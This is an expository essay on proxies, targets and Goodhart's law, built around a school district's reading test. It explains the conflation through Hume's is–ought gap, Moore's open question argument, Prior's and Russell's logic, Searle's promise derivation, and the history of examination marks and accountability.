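# Mistaking What Is Measured for What Is Good: Proxies, Targets and the Is–Ought Distinction

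## Measures, proxies and targets

People measure things to find out how the world is, and they set targets to decide how it ought to be. Measurement-target conflation is the mistake of assuming, without argument, that there ought to be more of a thing because people measure it, or measure it well. Philosophers, economists, education researchers and computer scientists have written about this mistake or its effects, usually under other names. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth lists some everyday pairs in which it can arise: people care about education and measure test scores, care about health and measure step counts, and care about welfare and measure GDP (gross domestic product, the total value of what an economy produces). Each measure is related to what people care about but leaves part of it out.

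The terms "measure", "proxy" and "target" are easiest to learn from a single hypothetical example. A school district gives all 8,000 of its pupils a reading test every spring. The test has 40 questions on vocabulary and short passages, and a pupil's score is the percentage of right answers. This year the average score is 62.

### The district's test

A measure (or metric) is a procedure that assigns numbers to some feature of the world, or a number it produces, so the spring test and the 62 are both measures. Philosophers disagree about what measuring involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes realists, who think a measurement estimates a property that exists independently of anyone's mind, and operationalists, who think the operations of measuring shape what the quantity-term means. An extreme operationalist could hold that "reading ability" just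 means whatever the spring test measures. Hardly anyone in the district would accept that, since it would make a child who had memorised the answer key an excellent reader.

The district wants to measure reading ability, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call such a thing a construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the idea by comparing a person's height with their socioeconomic status. Each ruler measurement equals the true height plus an error, ĥ = h + ε, and if the errors have no bias, the average of many measurements approaches h. Socioeconomic status can't be measured directly, so a researcher has to infer it from income, wealth, education or occupation, and has to assume something about how these relate to it. The crudest assumption is that status equals income. There are endless others, and measuring income more carefully will not show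 which is right. Reading ability presents the same problem. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a measure as a measure of its construct. A committee of American psychologists introduced the term shortly before Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out the idea at length.

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of something harder to measure. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, gives two reasons why a test score is always a proxy for what students have achieved. Large standardised tests are not suited to measuring some goals of schooling, such as the motivation to learn. Even where a test is suitable, it covers only a tiny sample of a huge domain. In Koretz's example of a vocabulary test, with figures from Education Week (2008), a typical high school student knows 11,000 root words and the test might ask about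 40 of them, or one in 275.

Proxies can simplify in other ways, as Neth points out. The spring test leaves out features that matter, such as whether children ever choose to read a book. If the district gives vocabulary and comprehension marks equal weight because nobody knows how much each should count, it may be using the right features with the wrong weights. If it counted library loans instead, it would be measuring something other than reading ability, in the hope that the two are correlated.

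A normative target is what people ought to bring about, stated as a value or goal rather than as an available number. The district's might be that every child leaves school able and willing to read what adult life requires. Many constructs are not targets. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a scoring system in the US justice system that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. That risk is a construct that officials measure, but no one thinks there ought to be more of it. A goal that someone pursues may not be a normative target either. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, define a goal as the state that a "regulator", meaning whatever steers the others by feedback, seeks to establish, and a regulator such as a school board can seek the wrong state.

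Finally, optimisation is choosing or changing things so that some quantity becomes as large as possible. John and colleagues count any feedback that pushes a proxy upwards, whether through incentives, reinforcement or selection. So the district optimises the score if it pays bonuses for gains. It also does so if each year it keeps the reading programmes from its top-scoring schools and drops the rest, even if no teacher is trying to raise scores. Testing alone is not optimising, because the district could record the 62 and never act on it.

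### Three roles for one number

A clerk who enters "the average score is 62" in the annual report is using the sentence to describe how the pupils did, which was to get an average of 62 per cent of the test right. A reading specialist who takes it as a sign that many pupils struggle with long words is using it as evidence about reading ability. A superintendent who reads it to the head teachers and adds that next year's average must be 70 is using it as an instruction to raise the number. Often the superintendent need not add anything, because in a district that ranks its schools, everybody in the room will understand the sentence alone as that instruction.

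An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe helps to keep these apart. *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a shopper who fills a basket from a list while a detective follows, listing what is in the basket. The two lists may match word for word, but if a list and the basket disagree, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

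Anscombe was writing about intention, but her test also applies to statistics. The test is what people change when the number and the world don't match. If the clerk discovers that one school's results went missing, the clerk corrects the 62. If the specialist listens to thirty low-scoring children and finds that they read well, the specialist raises their estimate of the children's reading and trusts the test less. Both revise a record or judgment to fit the facts, as the detective does. The superintendent, finding 62 where there should be 70, leaves the record alone and starts changing the schools, which makes the 70 a target, like the shopping list.

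People make this conflation when they move from a description or evidence to an instruction without an argument. Someone starting from a description might conclude that the district should raise a number because it tracks that number. Few people would accept this inference when it is stated so plainly, and it fails because of the is–ought gap, Hume's point that purely factual premises do not by themselves entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Starting from evidence is much more tempting. Someone might conclude that schools should raise a test score because the test is a good measure of reading and reading matters. But this gives no reason to think that the way the schools raise the score will also improve reading, or that the improvement will be worth what the district gives up for it.

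The district may well have such reasons. Suppose the specialist can show that pupils guess at long words and that daily practice in taking words apart helps them, and the board decides that this practice is worth giving up an hour a week of something else. Then "aim for 70" follows from these reasons, and nobody has confused what is measured with what is good. The mistake is to set the target without such reasons, though a policy set that way can still turn out well by luck.

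Testing specialists argue over a version of this distinction. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, separates what a set of scores means from whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. Strong evidence that a biology exam covers the biology curriculum supports treating the scores as a sign of biological knowledge, but it does not show that a state should withhold diplomas from students who fail. And if the diploma rule kept more students in school, that would not be evidence that the exam matched the curriculum. Cizek borrows a comparison from medicine, in which a man has a raised PSA reading (a blood marker for prostate cancer). Whether the reading accurately indicates cancer is a separate question from what the treatment will do.

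Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the opposite view, that "validity" is a single idea covering both interpretation and use. This is also the official definition in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook published jointly by three American professional bodies, AERA, APA and NCME. The view has some merit, because whether a score is a good enough guide to reading depends on whether the district wants to place one child in a class or compare a dozen schools. But it doesn't support the slide either. If validity applies to an interpretation for a proposed use, the superintendent's new use of the 62 needs its own support.

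Jacobs and Wallach warn against a related mistake, equating a construct with the procedure that measures it, and Koretz tells parents not to treat "her score on the test" as a synonym for "what she has learned". A parent can make this mistake without wanting anyone to raise the score, and a superintendent who knows that the score isn't reading can still make it the target. But confusing the score with reading and making it the target tend to go together, because someone who no longer distinguishes the two will think that raising the score is the same as improving reading.

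### Bad tests, bad goals and cheats

When a metric causes trouble, people tend to blame the test, the goal or the staff. Any one of these can be at fault alone, even when nobody has mistaken what is measured for what is good.

Suppose the test's answer key has two mistakes in it and the true average is 66. The district uses the scores only to track progress in reading, its aims are sound and its teachers are honest, so correcting the key solves the problem. Koretz mentions more ordinary sources of measurement error, such as a swap of one hard word for another, a bad night's sleep and an overheated exam room. These change individual scores but mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of pupils. A bias does not cancel out, and it can do serious harm even when nobody is confused about aims. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefits system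 that measured income over a rolling month. A claimant on £1,000 a month who was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000, and lose money they needed.

To see how a goal can itself be bad, suppose the board debates for a year and decides that reading lessons should teach speed. Pupils should read as many words a minute as they can, whether or not they understand them. The board buys stopwatches only after choosing this goal. Its measurements are exact and no one falsifies them, but the goal is poor, and only an argument about what reading is for will help. *Building less-flawed metrics* likewise treats confusion about the goal as a cause of failure separate from unsuitable data and from weak or misused correlations.

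A teacher who cheats by correcting pupils' wrong answers knows that the score differs from how well they read, and is counting on other people not to check. This can happen even when the test is excellent and the district uses it only to decide where to send reading specialists. Koretz lists seven kinds of test preparation, with cheating at the far end. Teaching more, working harder and working more effectively can raise both scores and learning, within limits. Between these and cheating are shifting lesson time towards tested material, aligning lessons with the test, and coaching pupils in its details. Any of those three can produce real gains in learning, higher scores without learning, or a mixture.

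The conflation happens in that middle ground, where the test is accurate, the goal is decent and the staff are honest. The board wants literate adults, so it writes "raise the average from 62 to 70" into its plan, and a conscientious head teacher replaces novels with short passages and multiple-choice questions. Koretz's vocabulary example shows how little has to be wrong beforehand. A magazine picks its interns partly with a fair test of 40 words, and someone teaches every applicant those 40 words just before the test. Scores rise sharply and the applicants do know the words, but the scores no longer show who has the larger vocabulary. In a separate piece for Education Week (2008), Koretz adds that testing a small sample is no great problem when the stakes are low, but becomes one when they are high, meaning that results bring rewards or penalties to people who can influence them.

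John and colleagues point to research in machine learning, where optimisation alone can make a proxy diverge from its goal, without anyone intending to game it.

### Why anyone uses a proxy

The district can't measure the real goal directly. Spending three hours with each child and a book would take 24,000 hours, roughly a full working year for sixteen people. Much of the goal concerns the adults these children will become, so results for this year's seven-year-olds won't be available until the 2040s. And no one can measure whether a child will keep wanting to read.

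Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, argues that institutions running competitive systems of any kind frequently cannot avoid proxies, and that this is why the dangers deserve attention. Time and resources are limited, so a test can include only so many questions. Long-term outcomes arrive too late to be used. A scientific journal, for example, would ideally know whether a study will replicate before accepting it. Decisions also require ranking the options on a single scale, and a rounded judgement of a school does not come as a single number.

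Convenience also affects which measures people choose. *Building less-flawed metrics* notes that the inventor of the h-index, a citation score for scientists, recommended it as easy to compute from an existing database. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the examples of schools, which care about academic success but record graduation, and hospitals, which care about quality of care but record readmissions. It calls it "proxy-construct mismatch" when the recorded outcome captures the construct only imperfectly.

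Neth's other pairs have the same origin. A phone counts steps automatically, while assessing someone's health takes a clinic and still misses things. Governments publish GDP regularly but cannot measure welfare directly. A step count can also play all three roles. "4,000 steps" describes a day's walking and is some evidence about fitness. The count becomes an instruction when the phone's owner walks around the kitchen late at night to reach 10,000. That is a bad instruction for someone with an inflamed knee, even though the count is accurate and health is a good goal.

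Telling the district to stop testing, or to wait for a perfect test, therefore doesn't help much. Many writers think the slide does damage. In its popular form, Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and Neth studies proxy failure, in which true value falls as someone maximises the proxy. But why is the slide an error at all, when the test is good and everyone wants children to read? And would the district prevent the harm by writing down its goal separately from its score, or would teachers who know what a low score can do to their school go on drilling short passages anyway?

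## Why a measurement alone cannot say what ought to be done

The superintendent's reasoning about the spring test would fit on an index card:

1. The average score on the test is 62.
2. The test is a good measure of reading ability.
3. So the district ought to raise the average score.

Lines 1 and 2 may both be true, but line 3 doesn't follow from them. A board member who thinks 62 is good enough, or who would rather spend the money on school meals, can accept the first two lines and reject the third without contradiction. The best-known account of this error is a single paragraph from the eighteenth century.

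### Hume's paragraph

The Scottish philosopher David Hume ends *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), by complaining about a habit in books on morality. An author reasons for a while about God or human affairs in sentences built on "is" and "is not", then suddenly every sentence has an "ought" or an "ought not". Hume calls the change imperceptible but "of the last consequence", meaning extremely important. An "ought" expresses a new relation, so the author should explain how to deduce it from entirely different relations. Hume adds that authors seldom do this, and that readers who watched for the change would see through all the common systems of morality.

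Philosophers read this paragraph in two main ways. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, takes it as a point about logic. The conclusion of a valid argument contains only what the premises contain, so if "ought" appears in the conclusion but not in the premises, the argument is invalid. The point does not depend on Hume's own theory, which traces morality to feeling. Pigden agrees with J. L. Mackie that the paragraph is an afterthought, and notes that Thomas Reid, who thought moral judgements describe how things are, readily accepted the point.

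The other reading gives more weight to the end of the paragraph, where Hume says that the distinction between vice and virtue is not "perceiv'd by reason". Pigden's paper opens by quoting the paragraph but stops just before that sentence. On this reading, Hume is summing up the whole section, whose main argument is about motivation. Moral judgements move people to act, but reason only discovers what is true or false and by itself moves nobody, so moral judgements cannot come from reason alone. Hume also asks readers to examine a wilful murder from every side and look for the fact they call vice. He says they will find motives, passions and thoughts, but no vice until they notice their own disapproval.

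The text supports both readings. "Deduction" is a logician's word, but the last sentence and the paragraph's position connect the passage to the earlier argument about reason. The logical reading is enough to answer the superintendent, and it is safer to rely on because it assumes less. Someone who believes that reason discovers moral truths can still agree that line 3 doesn't follow from lines 1 and 2.

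In the section on reason, though, Hume says reason can influence conduct in only two ways. People can use it to learn that something they would care about exists. They can also use it to work out what causes what, and so how to get what they want. A report that 900 of the district's pupils can't get through a page might move a board that cares about those children, and research on phonics might then show the board how to help them. On Hume's view, neither the report nor the research could make the board care about the children in the first place.

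### The missing premise

A bridge premise is a normative premise added to an argument to link its facts to a conclusion about what ought to be done. Pigden illustrates it with a believer who argues from "God commands that I do X" to "I ought to do X". The argument becomes valid once the believer adds "If God commands that I do X, then I ought to do X", but that premise is itself a moral principle, which theists as well as atheists might dispute.

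The superintendent could repair the index card in the same way, by adding this line:

2a. If something is a good measure of reading ability, the district ought to raise it.

Adding 2a makes the argument valid, but 2a is false. The average share of right answers is 62 per cent, so the average share of wrong answers is 38 per cent, and the second figure measures reading ability exactly as well as the first. According to 2a, the district ought to raise both, which is impossible because they always add up to 100. A measure's accuracy doesn't determine whether it should be raised or lowered. People in the district know that they want more right answers because they already want children to read, a goal that isn't written on the card.

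The philosopher Brad Hooker complains that some utilitarians make their theories look scientific, so that their moral conclusions seem to need no moral assumptions. Colburn reports the complaint in the introduction to the Aristotelian Society's *Methods in Ethics* (2015), and compares this to pulling a rabbit out of a hat. A bar chart at a board meeting can also make a conclusion about what ought to be done seem to need no moral assumptions.

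There are better candidates than 2a. Someone might argue that good reading simply consists in getting a high score, so anyone who wants good readers already wants high scores. Or they might argue that reading ought to improve and that raising the score will improve it.

### Is a high score what good reading is?

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, the philosopher G. E. Moore (1903) argues that no definition of "good" can succeed, because people can still sensibly ask whether the thing it describes is good. He considers the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". On that definition, asking whether it is good to desire to desire A would mean asking whether the desire to desire A is one of the things we desire to desire. Nobody who asks the question has anything so complicated in mind. People can also understand doubting that the things they desire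 to desire are good, so they must have two different notions in mind. Philosophers call this the open question argument.

The same test works on reading. Suppose Amina scored 95, and her teacher asks whether she reads well. If "reads well" meant "scores highly", the teacher would be asking whether a girl who scored highly scored highly. But a teacher who has just found the answer key in Amina's bag knows her score and still has reason to ask whether she reads well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* points out, people can ask the same kind of question using "ought" or "right" in place of "good". A board can agree that a policy would raise the average and still debate whether it ought to adopt it.

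Moore's argument has a well-known weakness. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. For example, people could once reasonably ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Pigden objects that goodness might likewise be identical to some natural property, even if the meanings of the words don't show it. The encyclopedia says that the argument is a foundation for some theories and that their opponents consider it a crude fallacy. Moore himself conceded faults in his original presentation in a preface he never finished.

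None of this helps the superintendent much. If reading well and scoring highly were the same thing, as water and H₂O are, nobody could do one without the other, but Amina does. Pigden would also count a claim that goodness is identical with some natural property as a moral premise, so a superintendent who relied on such a claim would have to state and defend it.

Moore's most famous target was John Stuart Mill, who writes in *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism*, that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. In the same way, he argues, the sole evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. In *Hedonism*, another chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore objects that "visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means what ought to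 be desired, just as "detestable" means what ought to be detested. People have bad desires, so wanting something doesn't settle whether they ought to want it.

This is a little unfair to Mill, who wrote "evidence". Footprints are evidence of a burglar, and nobody thinks that "burglar" means footprints. Mill may have been relying on a principle that what people want for its own sake is some guide to what is worth wanting. That is a respectable principle, but it is a bridge premise, and Moore is right that the resemblance between "visible" and "desirable" doesn't supply it. (In AI research, Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, finds the same gap between records of what people chose and what they ought to choose.)

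School systems use the word "achievement" in two senses. When an annual report gives a district's achievement as 62, the word means marks. When the board resolves that schools ought to raise achievement, the word suggests something worth achieving. Anyone who goes from the report to the resolution without noticing the change makes the mistake that Moore saw in Mill's use of "desirable".

### Does raising the score improve reading?

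A more careful superintendent would admit that the score isn't the same thing as reading, and argue like this:

1. Pupils' reading ought to improve.
2. Raising the average score would improve it.
3. So, unless something else matters more, the district ought to raise the average score.

Line 1 is openly normative, so Hume's objection doesn't apply to the argument. The "unless" in line 3 covers a premise that people often leave out. Priestley (1985), in *Mill's Utilitarianism*, finds the same omission in Mill, who argues that happiness is the only thing desirable for its own sake and concludes that people should do whatever produces most of it. That conclusion needs a further premise, that people should do something if and only if its consequences would be more desirable than those of any alternative. Likewise, showing that reading is good doesn't settle whether the district should pursue it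 at the expense of music or sleep.

The argument is most likely to fail at line 2, which makes a causal claim that people usually support with a correlation.

Suppose reading specialists spend three hours with each of 200 pupils and grade their reading on the same scale as the test. The correlation between these grades and the test scores is 0.8, which most people would take as a sign of a good test. A simple model could produce this result. Let each score be S = R + T, where R is how well the child reads and T is everything else that affects the score, such as luck and a knack for multiple choice. Assume that R and T are unrelated, with standard deviations of 8 and 6. Then S has a standard deviation of 10 (because 64 + 36 = 100), and its correlation with R is 8/10, or 0.8. If one pupil scored 8 points higher than another, the best guess is that the first reads about 5 points better, since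 each extra point of score predicts 0.64 of a point of reading.

Now suppose the district raises the average score by 8 points. Teaching children to read better would do this by raising R by 8, while drilling them in multiple choice would raise T by 8 and leave R unchanged. The specialists found their correlation of 0.8 before the district did either, and it fits both outcomes equally well. Using it to predict the gain in R gives 5 points, which is wrong in both cases.

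Hume argued that people learn what causes what only from experience, never by inspecting the things themselves. To get that experience, the district would have to try the new lessons in some schools and not in others, then have someone listen to the children read.

Suppose a thermometer under a sick child's tongue reads 39.5 °C. The reading is very good evidence of a fever, because her body heat warmed the thermometer. Her father then holds it under the cold tap until it reads 37 °C. The reading is now normal for a healthy child, but she is as ill as before. A better thermometer wouldn't have helped her, because it would only have measured the temperature of the tap water more precisely.

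The father's values are sound, since he wants his daughter to be well, but he is mistaken about the means. Hume regarded such mistakes as innocent. He gives the example of a man who sees a fruit in the distance, wrongly thinks it delicious, and then chooses the wrong way of reaching it, and who is more to be pitied than blamed. An argument from a measurement to an instruction can therefore fail in two ways. It may lack a norm, as the one on the index card did, or it may combine a good norm with a false belief about causes.

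Paracetamol lowers the thermometer reading by lowering a feverish child's temperature, and she may well feel better, but if she has an infection, the drug does not treat it. Test preparation in schools is often similar. It changes something in the pupil, but nobody can tell from the score alone whether it changed her reading ability.

### Prior's tea-drinkers

The case against the index card rests on the rule that facts alone never entail an ought. Logicians have found it hard to state this rule in a form that is true. Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022) lists philosophers who have defended some form of it and those who have rejected one. Arthur Prior and Elizabeth Anscombe are on both lists, Anscombe for two papers published in the same year.

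Prior, a logician from New Zealand, defended the rule in 1949 and attacked it in 1960. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book by Russell with the same title, boils the attack down to a pair of arguments. Here is one of them:

- Many people in England drink tea.
- So either many people in England drink tea, or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This is valid, because "A or B" follows from "A" whatever B may be. The other runs as follows:

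- It is not the case that many people in England drink tea.
- Either many people in England drink tea, or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- So every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This is valid too, by elimination. The either–or sentence appears in both arguments. If it is a moral sentence, the argument that ends with it draws a moral conclusion from a plain fact about tea. If it isn't, the argument for shooting New Zealanders draws a moral conclusion from premises that aren't moral. Either way, one of the arguments derives an ought from an is.

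Even if Prior is right, the superintendent gains nothing useful. From "the average is 62" it follows that either the average is 62 or the district ought to sell its school buses. But that sentence is true because the average is 62, so the board learns nothing about buses from it. To conclude that the district ought to sell them, the superintendent would need to learn that the average is not 62 and still have a reason to believe the either-or sentence. That reason would have to include some view about what the district ought to do with its buses.

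Pigden made this sense of a trick precise with a theorem. The argument that starts from the popularity of tea stays valid if "is a hedgehog" replaces "ought to be shot", but nobody would say that this derives a conclusion about hedgehogs from a fact about tea. On Pigden's definition, a word is vacuous in a conclusion if any other word of the same grammatical type could replace it throughout and leave the argument valid. Pigden proves that a non-logical term is vacuous in the conclusion of a valid argument if it does not appear in the premises. To apply this result to "ought", Pigden has to deny that deontic logic is really logic, because the many logicians who work on it treat "ought" as logical vocabulary, like "not" or "all".

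Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, noticed that Prior's trick also works against rules that hardly anyone doubts, such as the rule that particular cases never entail a universal claim, or that claims about the past never entail a claim about the future. For example, "it rained yesterday" entails "either it rained yesterday or the sun will explode tomorrow", but this doesn't help anyone predict whether the sun will explode. Philosophers keep the rule about the future and try to state it more carefully, and Restall and Russell thought Hume's rule deserved the same treatment.

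Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, showed that under Restall and Russell's first definitions, "Every citizen ought to vote" was neither descriptive nor normative, so their theorem didn't cover it. A version of Hume's law that leaves out such an ordinary moral sentence isn't much use. Russell's later paper fixes this with a different definition.

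A model contains a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world. Some of these worlds are "superb", meaning that everything in them is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that p" is true if p is true in every superb world. What Russell calls an S-shift changes which worlds count as superb, but leaves the worlds and all the facts in them the same. A sentence is normative if, in at least one model, it is true and an S-shift makes it false. By this definition, "The average ought to be 70" is normative but "The average is 62" is not, because changing the standards doesn't change anybody's marks.

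Russell proves that a set of premises that is not normative does not entail a normative conclusion, unless the conclusion remains true under every S-shift of every picture in which the premises are true. To prove this, suppose the exception doesn't apply. Then there is a picture in which the premises are true, and an S-shift of it in which the conclusion is false. The premises are still true after the shift, because the set is not normative. The shifted picture therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

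This deals with both of Prior's arguments. If tea-drinking is common in England, no change of standards can make the either–or sentence false, so the argument with that premise falls under the exception. In the argument for shooting New Zealanders, a change of standards can make at least one premise false, so the premises taken together are already normative.

Russell defends the exception, which may look like a way to exclude whatever refutes the rule, on the grounds that other barriers need it too. An amnesiac normally can't work out who he is from a list of impersonal facts, but a patient can learn something about himself from "everyone in this hospital has been vaccinated" if he is there. The exception applies when, given the premises, the thing that the conclusion depends on can't affect whether the conclusion is true. That seems fair, and it also explains a real case in which facts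 settle a question about what someone ought to do. If no school could reach an average of 100, then it isn't true that any school ought to. (*How to Prove Hume's Law* credits George Mavrodes with this counterexample, from 1964.) *A Relevant Framework for Barriers to Entailment* offers a rival repair using relevance logic, a family of logics that require a connection in content between premises and conclusion.

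The exception does not apply to the index card. The card's lines about the 62 and the quality of the test are true whether the district raises the score in the superb worlds or leaves it alone there. So they do not entail that the district ought to raise it.

### Jones's five dollars

Russell's theorem applies only after someone has sorted the premises into normative and non-normative ones, and that sorting can itself be controversial. The philosopher John Searle had exploited this decades earlier. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, starts with a man making a noise and ends with an obligation:

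1. Jones says aloud, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. In saying this, Jones has made Smith a promise.
3. In promising, Jones has taken on an obligation to hand over the money.
4. So Jones now has that obligation.
5. So Jones ought to hand over the money.

Searle fills the gaps with further premises. To get from 1 to 2, he adds that anyone who says these words in the right conditions makes a promise, and that the conditions held: Jones was conscious, spoke English, wasn't acting in a play, and so on. To get from 2 to 3, he adds that a promise is, by definition, an act of placing oneself under an obligation. The last two steps assume that other things are equal, so that Smith hasn't released Jones from the promise and no greater duty overrides it. According to Searle, these premises are all facts, definitions or points about how people use words, so the argument reaches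 a plain "ought" without relying on a moral principle.

Antony Flew replied the same year in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"* (1964). He separates a detached report of how people use a word from the use of that word by someone who accepts the commitments that go with it. An observer can describe the conditions under which a community calls a man an "apostate", and can see that a particular man meets them, without agreeing that he has done anything wrong. The observer can likewise report that Jones did what these people call promising. But someone who says without reservation that Jones promised, and so owes the money, accepts the institution of promising, and Flew holds that the norm enters with this acceptance.

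Searle had anticipated something like this. He says the detached version is a different argument, so its failure to reach an "ought" doesn't show that the original fails. Sikora (1975) agrees that a promise entails at least some obligation but denies that anyone can establish on purely factual grounds that a person has promised. This looks like the best diagnosis, because the closer the tie between "promise" and "ought", the harder it is to believe that "Jones promised" only reports the sounds he made. Searle would reply that this begs the question, and the dispute has never really ended.

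The superintendent doesn't need to wait for the debate over Searle's argument to be settled. Suppose a head teacher signs a form saying "I hereby promise to bring my school's average up to 70." If Searle is right, then other things being equal she ought to do it. But her obligation comes from the promise, and she would have had the same kind of obligation if she had promised to repaint the gym. The quality of the test plays no part in the derivation, so even if the derivation succeeds, it doesn't show that what ought to be done follows from the index card alone.

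Searle also explains why people who work with targets seldom notice that an argument is missing. He separates questions asked inside an institution from questions asked about it. Inside the institution of promising, "Ought people to keep their promises?" is as empty as "Do triangles have three sides?" Asked from outside, it is a real question about whether to have such an institution. Similarly, in an accountability scheme where "target" means the number a school has to reach, "Ought we to reach our target?" sounds silly, and a head teacher might work under the scheme for twenty years without hearing an argument for the number.

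### Norms, facts and thermometers

The is–ought gap doesn't show that norms have no basis, or that "children ought to learn to read" is only a matter of taste, though some people conclude this. As Pigden observes in the review of Russell's book, claims about the past don't entail claims about the future, yet no one thinks this makes claims about the future neither true nor false. The is–ought gap is the same kind of barrier to entailment. Hare and some other philosophers of the 1950s held that value judgements are more like commands than statements, but they needed arguments beyond the gap itself to support this.

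At a symposium in 1891, which Colburn describes in the Aristotelian Society's volume, J. H. Muirhead and G. F. Stout argued that scientific belief is itself a normative matter. To call the spring test a good measure is to recommend believing what it indicates. Anyone who rejected every norm that doesn't follow from facts would have to give up that recommendation too.

Facts still matter to what people ought to do. A bridge premise usually contains a condition, and facts determine whether it is met. A school can't apply the premise "If a child can't read by nine, the school ought to give her extra help" until someone finds out whether she can read. Karl Popper, whom Flew quotes at length, held that decisions pertain to facts although nobody can derive them from facts. His example is the decision to oppose slavery, which doesn't depend on people being born free. Even if they were born in chains,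 many of us might still demand that someone remove the chains, but that demand would make no sense if there were no chains. Some words, such as "literate", combine a fact and a judgement, which makes premises harder to sort, but both are still needed.

Measures remain useful for the same reason. The girl's father was right to take her temperature, and a reading of 39.5°C was a good reason to ring the doctor, given that he wanted her well. If the board decides that no child should leave primary school unable to read a page, it will need to find the children who can't, and with 8,000 pupils, a 40-question test is a sensible way to start.

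## How measures came to be used as standards of performance

Keith Hoskin, who studies how accounting and schooling developed together, has traced part of the history of arguments like the superintendent's. In *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), he argues that a measure which is also a target conflates "is" with "ought", because it both describes and prescribes.

Suppose a student gets 54 in an examination at a college that expects 60. The 54 is a report of the marks she earned, and everyone who sees it also knows that she was supposed to earn more. Hoskin's argument helps to explain why she is unlikely to question that expectation. Her reasoning might go like this:

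1. The examiners set fair questions, marked every script alike and added up correctly.
2. So I have no good objection to the 54 as a report.
3. The 54 is also a demand that I do better.
4. So I have no good objection to the demand.

Line 4 doesn't follow. Careful marking is a reason to trust the reported mark, but not a reason for the college to expect 60 or to examine Latin verse at all. The demand seems as authoritative as the mark because it reaches the student on the same slip of paper, in the same units and from the same examiners. If she protests, she will probably sound as if she is disputing the examiners' addition.

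This explains well why the conflation is tempting, but it doesn't apply to every measure that is also a target. One number, like the district's 62, can be both a report and an instruction without anybody confusing the two. The student's college makes a mistake only if it tries to justify the 60 by pointing to the fairness of the marking.

### Cambridge in 1792

In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern draws on Hoskin's history to explain the spread of audit (official scrutiny of teaching, research and administration) in British universities. By her account, Cambridge colleges were already competing with one another in the 1760s through the tripos, the university's degree examination. Under a 1792 proposal, examiners would give every answer a numerical mark and declare the best candidate "Number One".

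If an examiner gives Smith 71 and Brown 68, rather than just judging Smith's answers better, a stranger can compare the results with last year's. A tutor can also set a goal of 70 before the exam, which is hard to do with "better than Brown". Strathern adds that writing also mattered, because it kept the results permanently available for inspection. Measurement brought what she calls "a new morality of attainment", because once people could measure human performance, they could set targets for it.

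Hoskin and Macve (1986), in *Accounting and the Examination*, date the modern examination, written and numerically graded, to around 1800. They contrast it with the bookkeeping of medieval merchants such as Datini, who left 574 account books and more than 150,000 letters. Such records helped merchants control their goods, spending and subordinates, but Hoskin and Macve argue that people themselves became something to calculate only when they were given numerical marks. Companies later built the same kind of evaluation into their management accounts, apparently first on the American railroads.

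The phrase in Hoskin's title, "the awful idea of accountability", also dates from around 1800, when "awful" could still mean awe-inspiring. Hoskin distinguishes accountability from responsibility. A responsible steward answers for certain duties and takes proper care of what is entrusted to him. According to Hoskin and Strathern, an accountable steward must also show improvement in figures.

Examinations were probably one of several sources of this habit, which seems too widespread to have come from one university's marking scheme. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, trace the publication of performance against targets at least as far back as Jeremy Bentham's plans for managing prisons. Those plans also date from the 1790s, so Hoskin has the period about right.

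Hoskin also claims that performance measures contained targets from the beginning. The marks proposed in 1792 were meant to find Number One. If Hoskin is right, examiners never used these marks only to describe their students. That fits poorly with the familiar account in which a purely descriptive measure later becomes a target.

### Goodhart's remark about money

The familiar story comes from economics. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply, the total of cash and certain kinds of bank deposit, hoping that managing it would help them control inflation. The total can be defined in several ways, and each country chose the definition that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, recalls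 in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the totals that the banks had chosen as targets.

At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and says it was based only on limited observation. Chance may explain some of what he had noticed. If a bank picks a total for its excellent record, that record is probably due partly to luck, so the total is likely to do worse afterwards. The oil shock and the surge in inflation of 1973–74 would also have disturbed the figures, whatever the banks had targeted.

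Goodhart contrasts the joke with the Lucas critique, a more thoroughly worked-out argument in economics. According to that critique, people change their behaviour when the authorities change how they control them, because they now have an incentive to meet the target. Goodhart thinks his law is a little more general, because the authorities have incentives too. Once they have set a target, they want to show that somebody has met it, and they may overlook some manipulation to announce a success.

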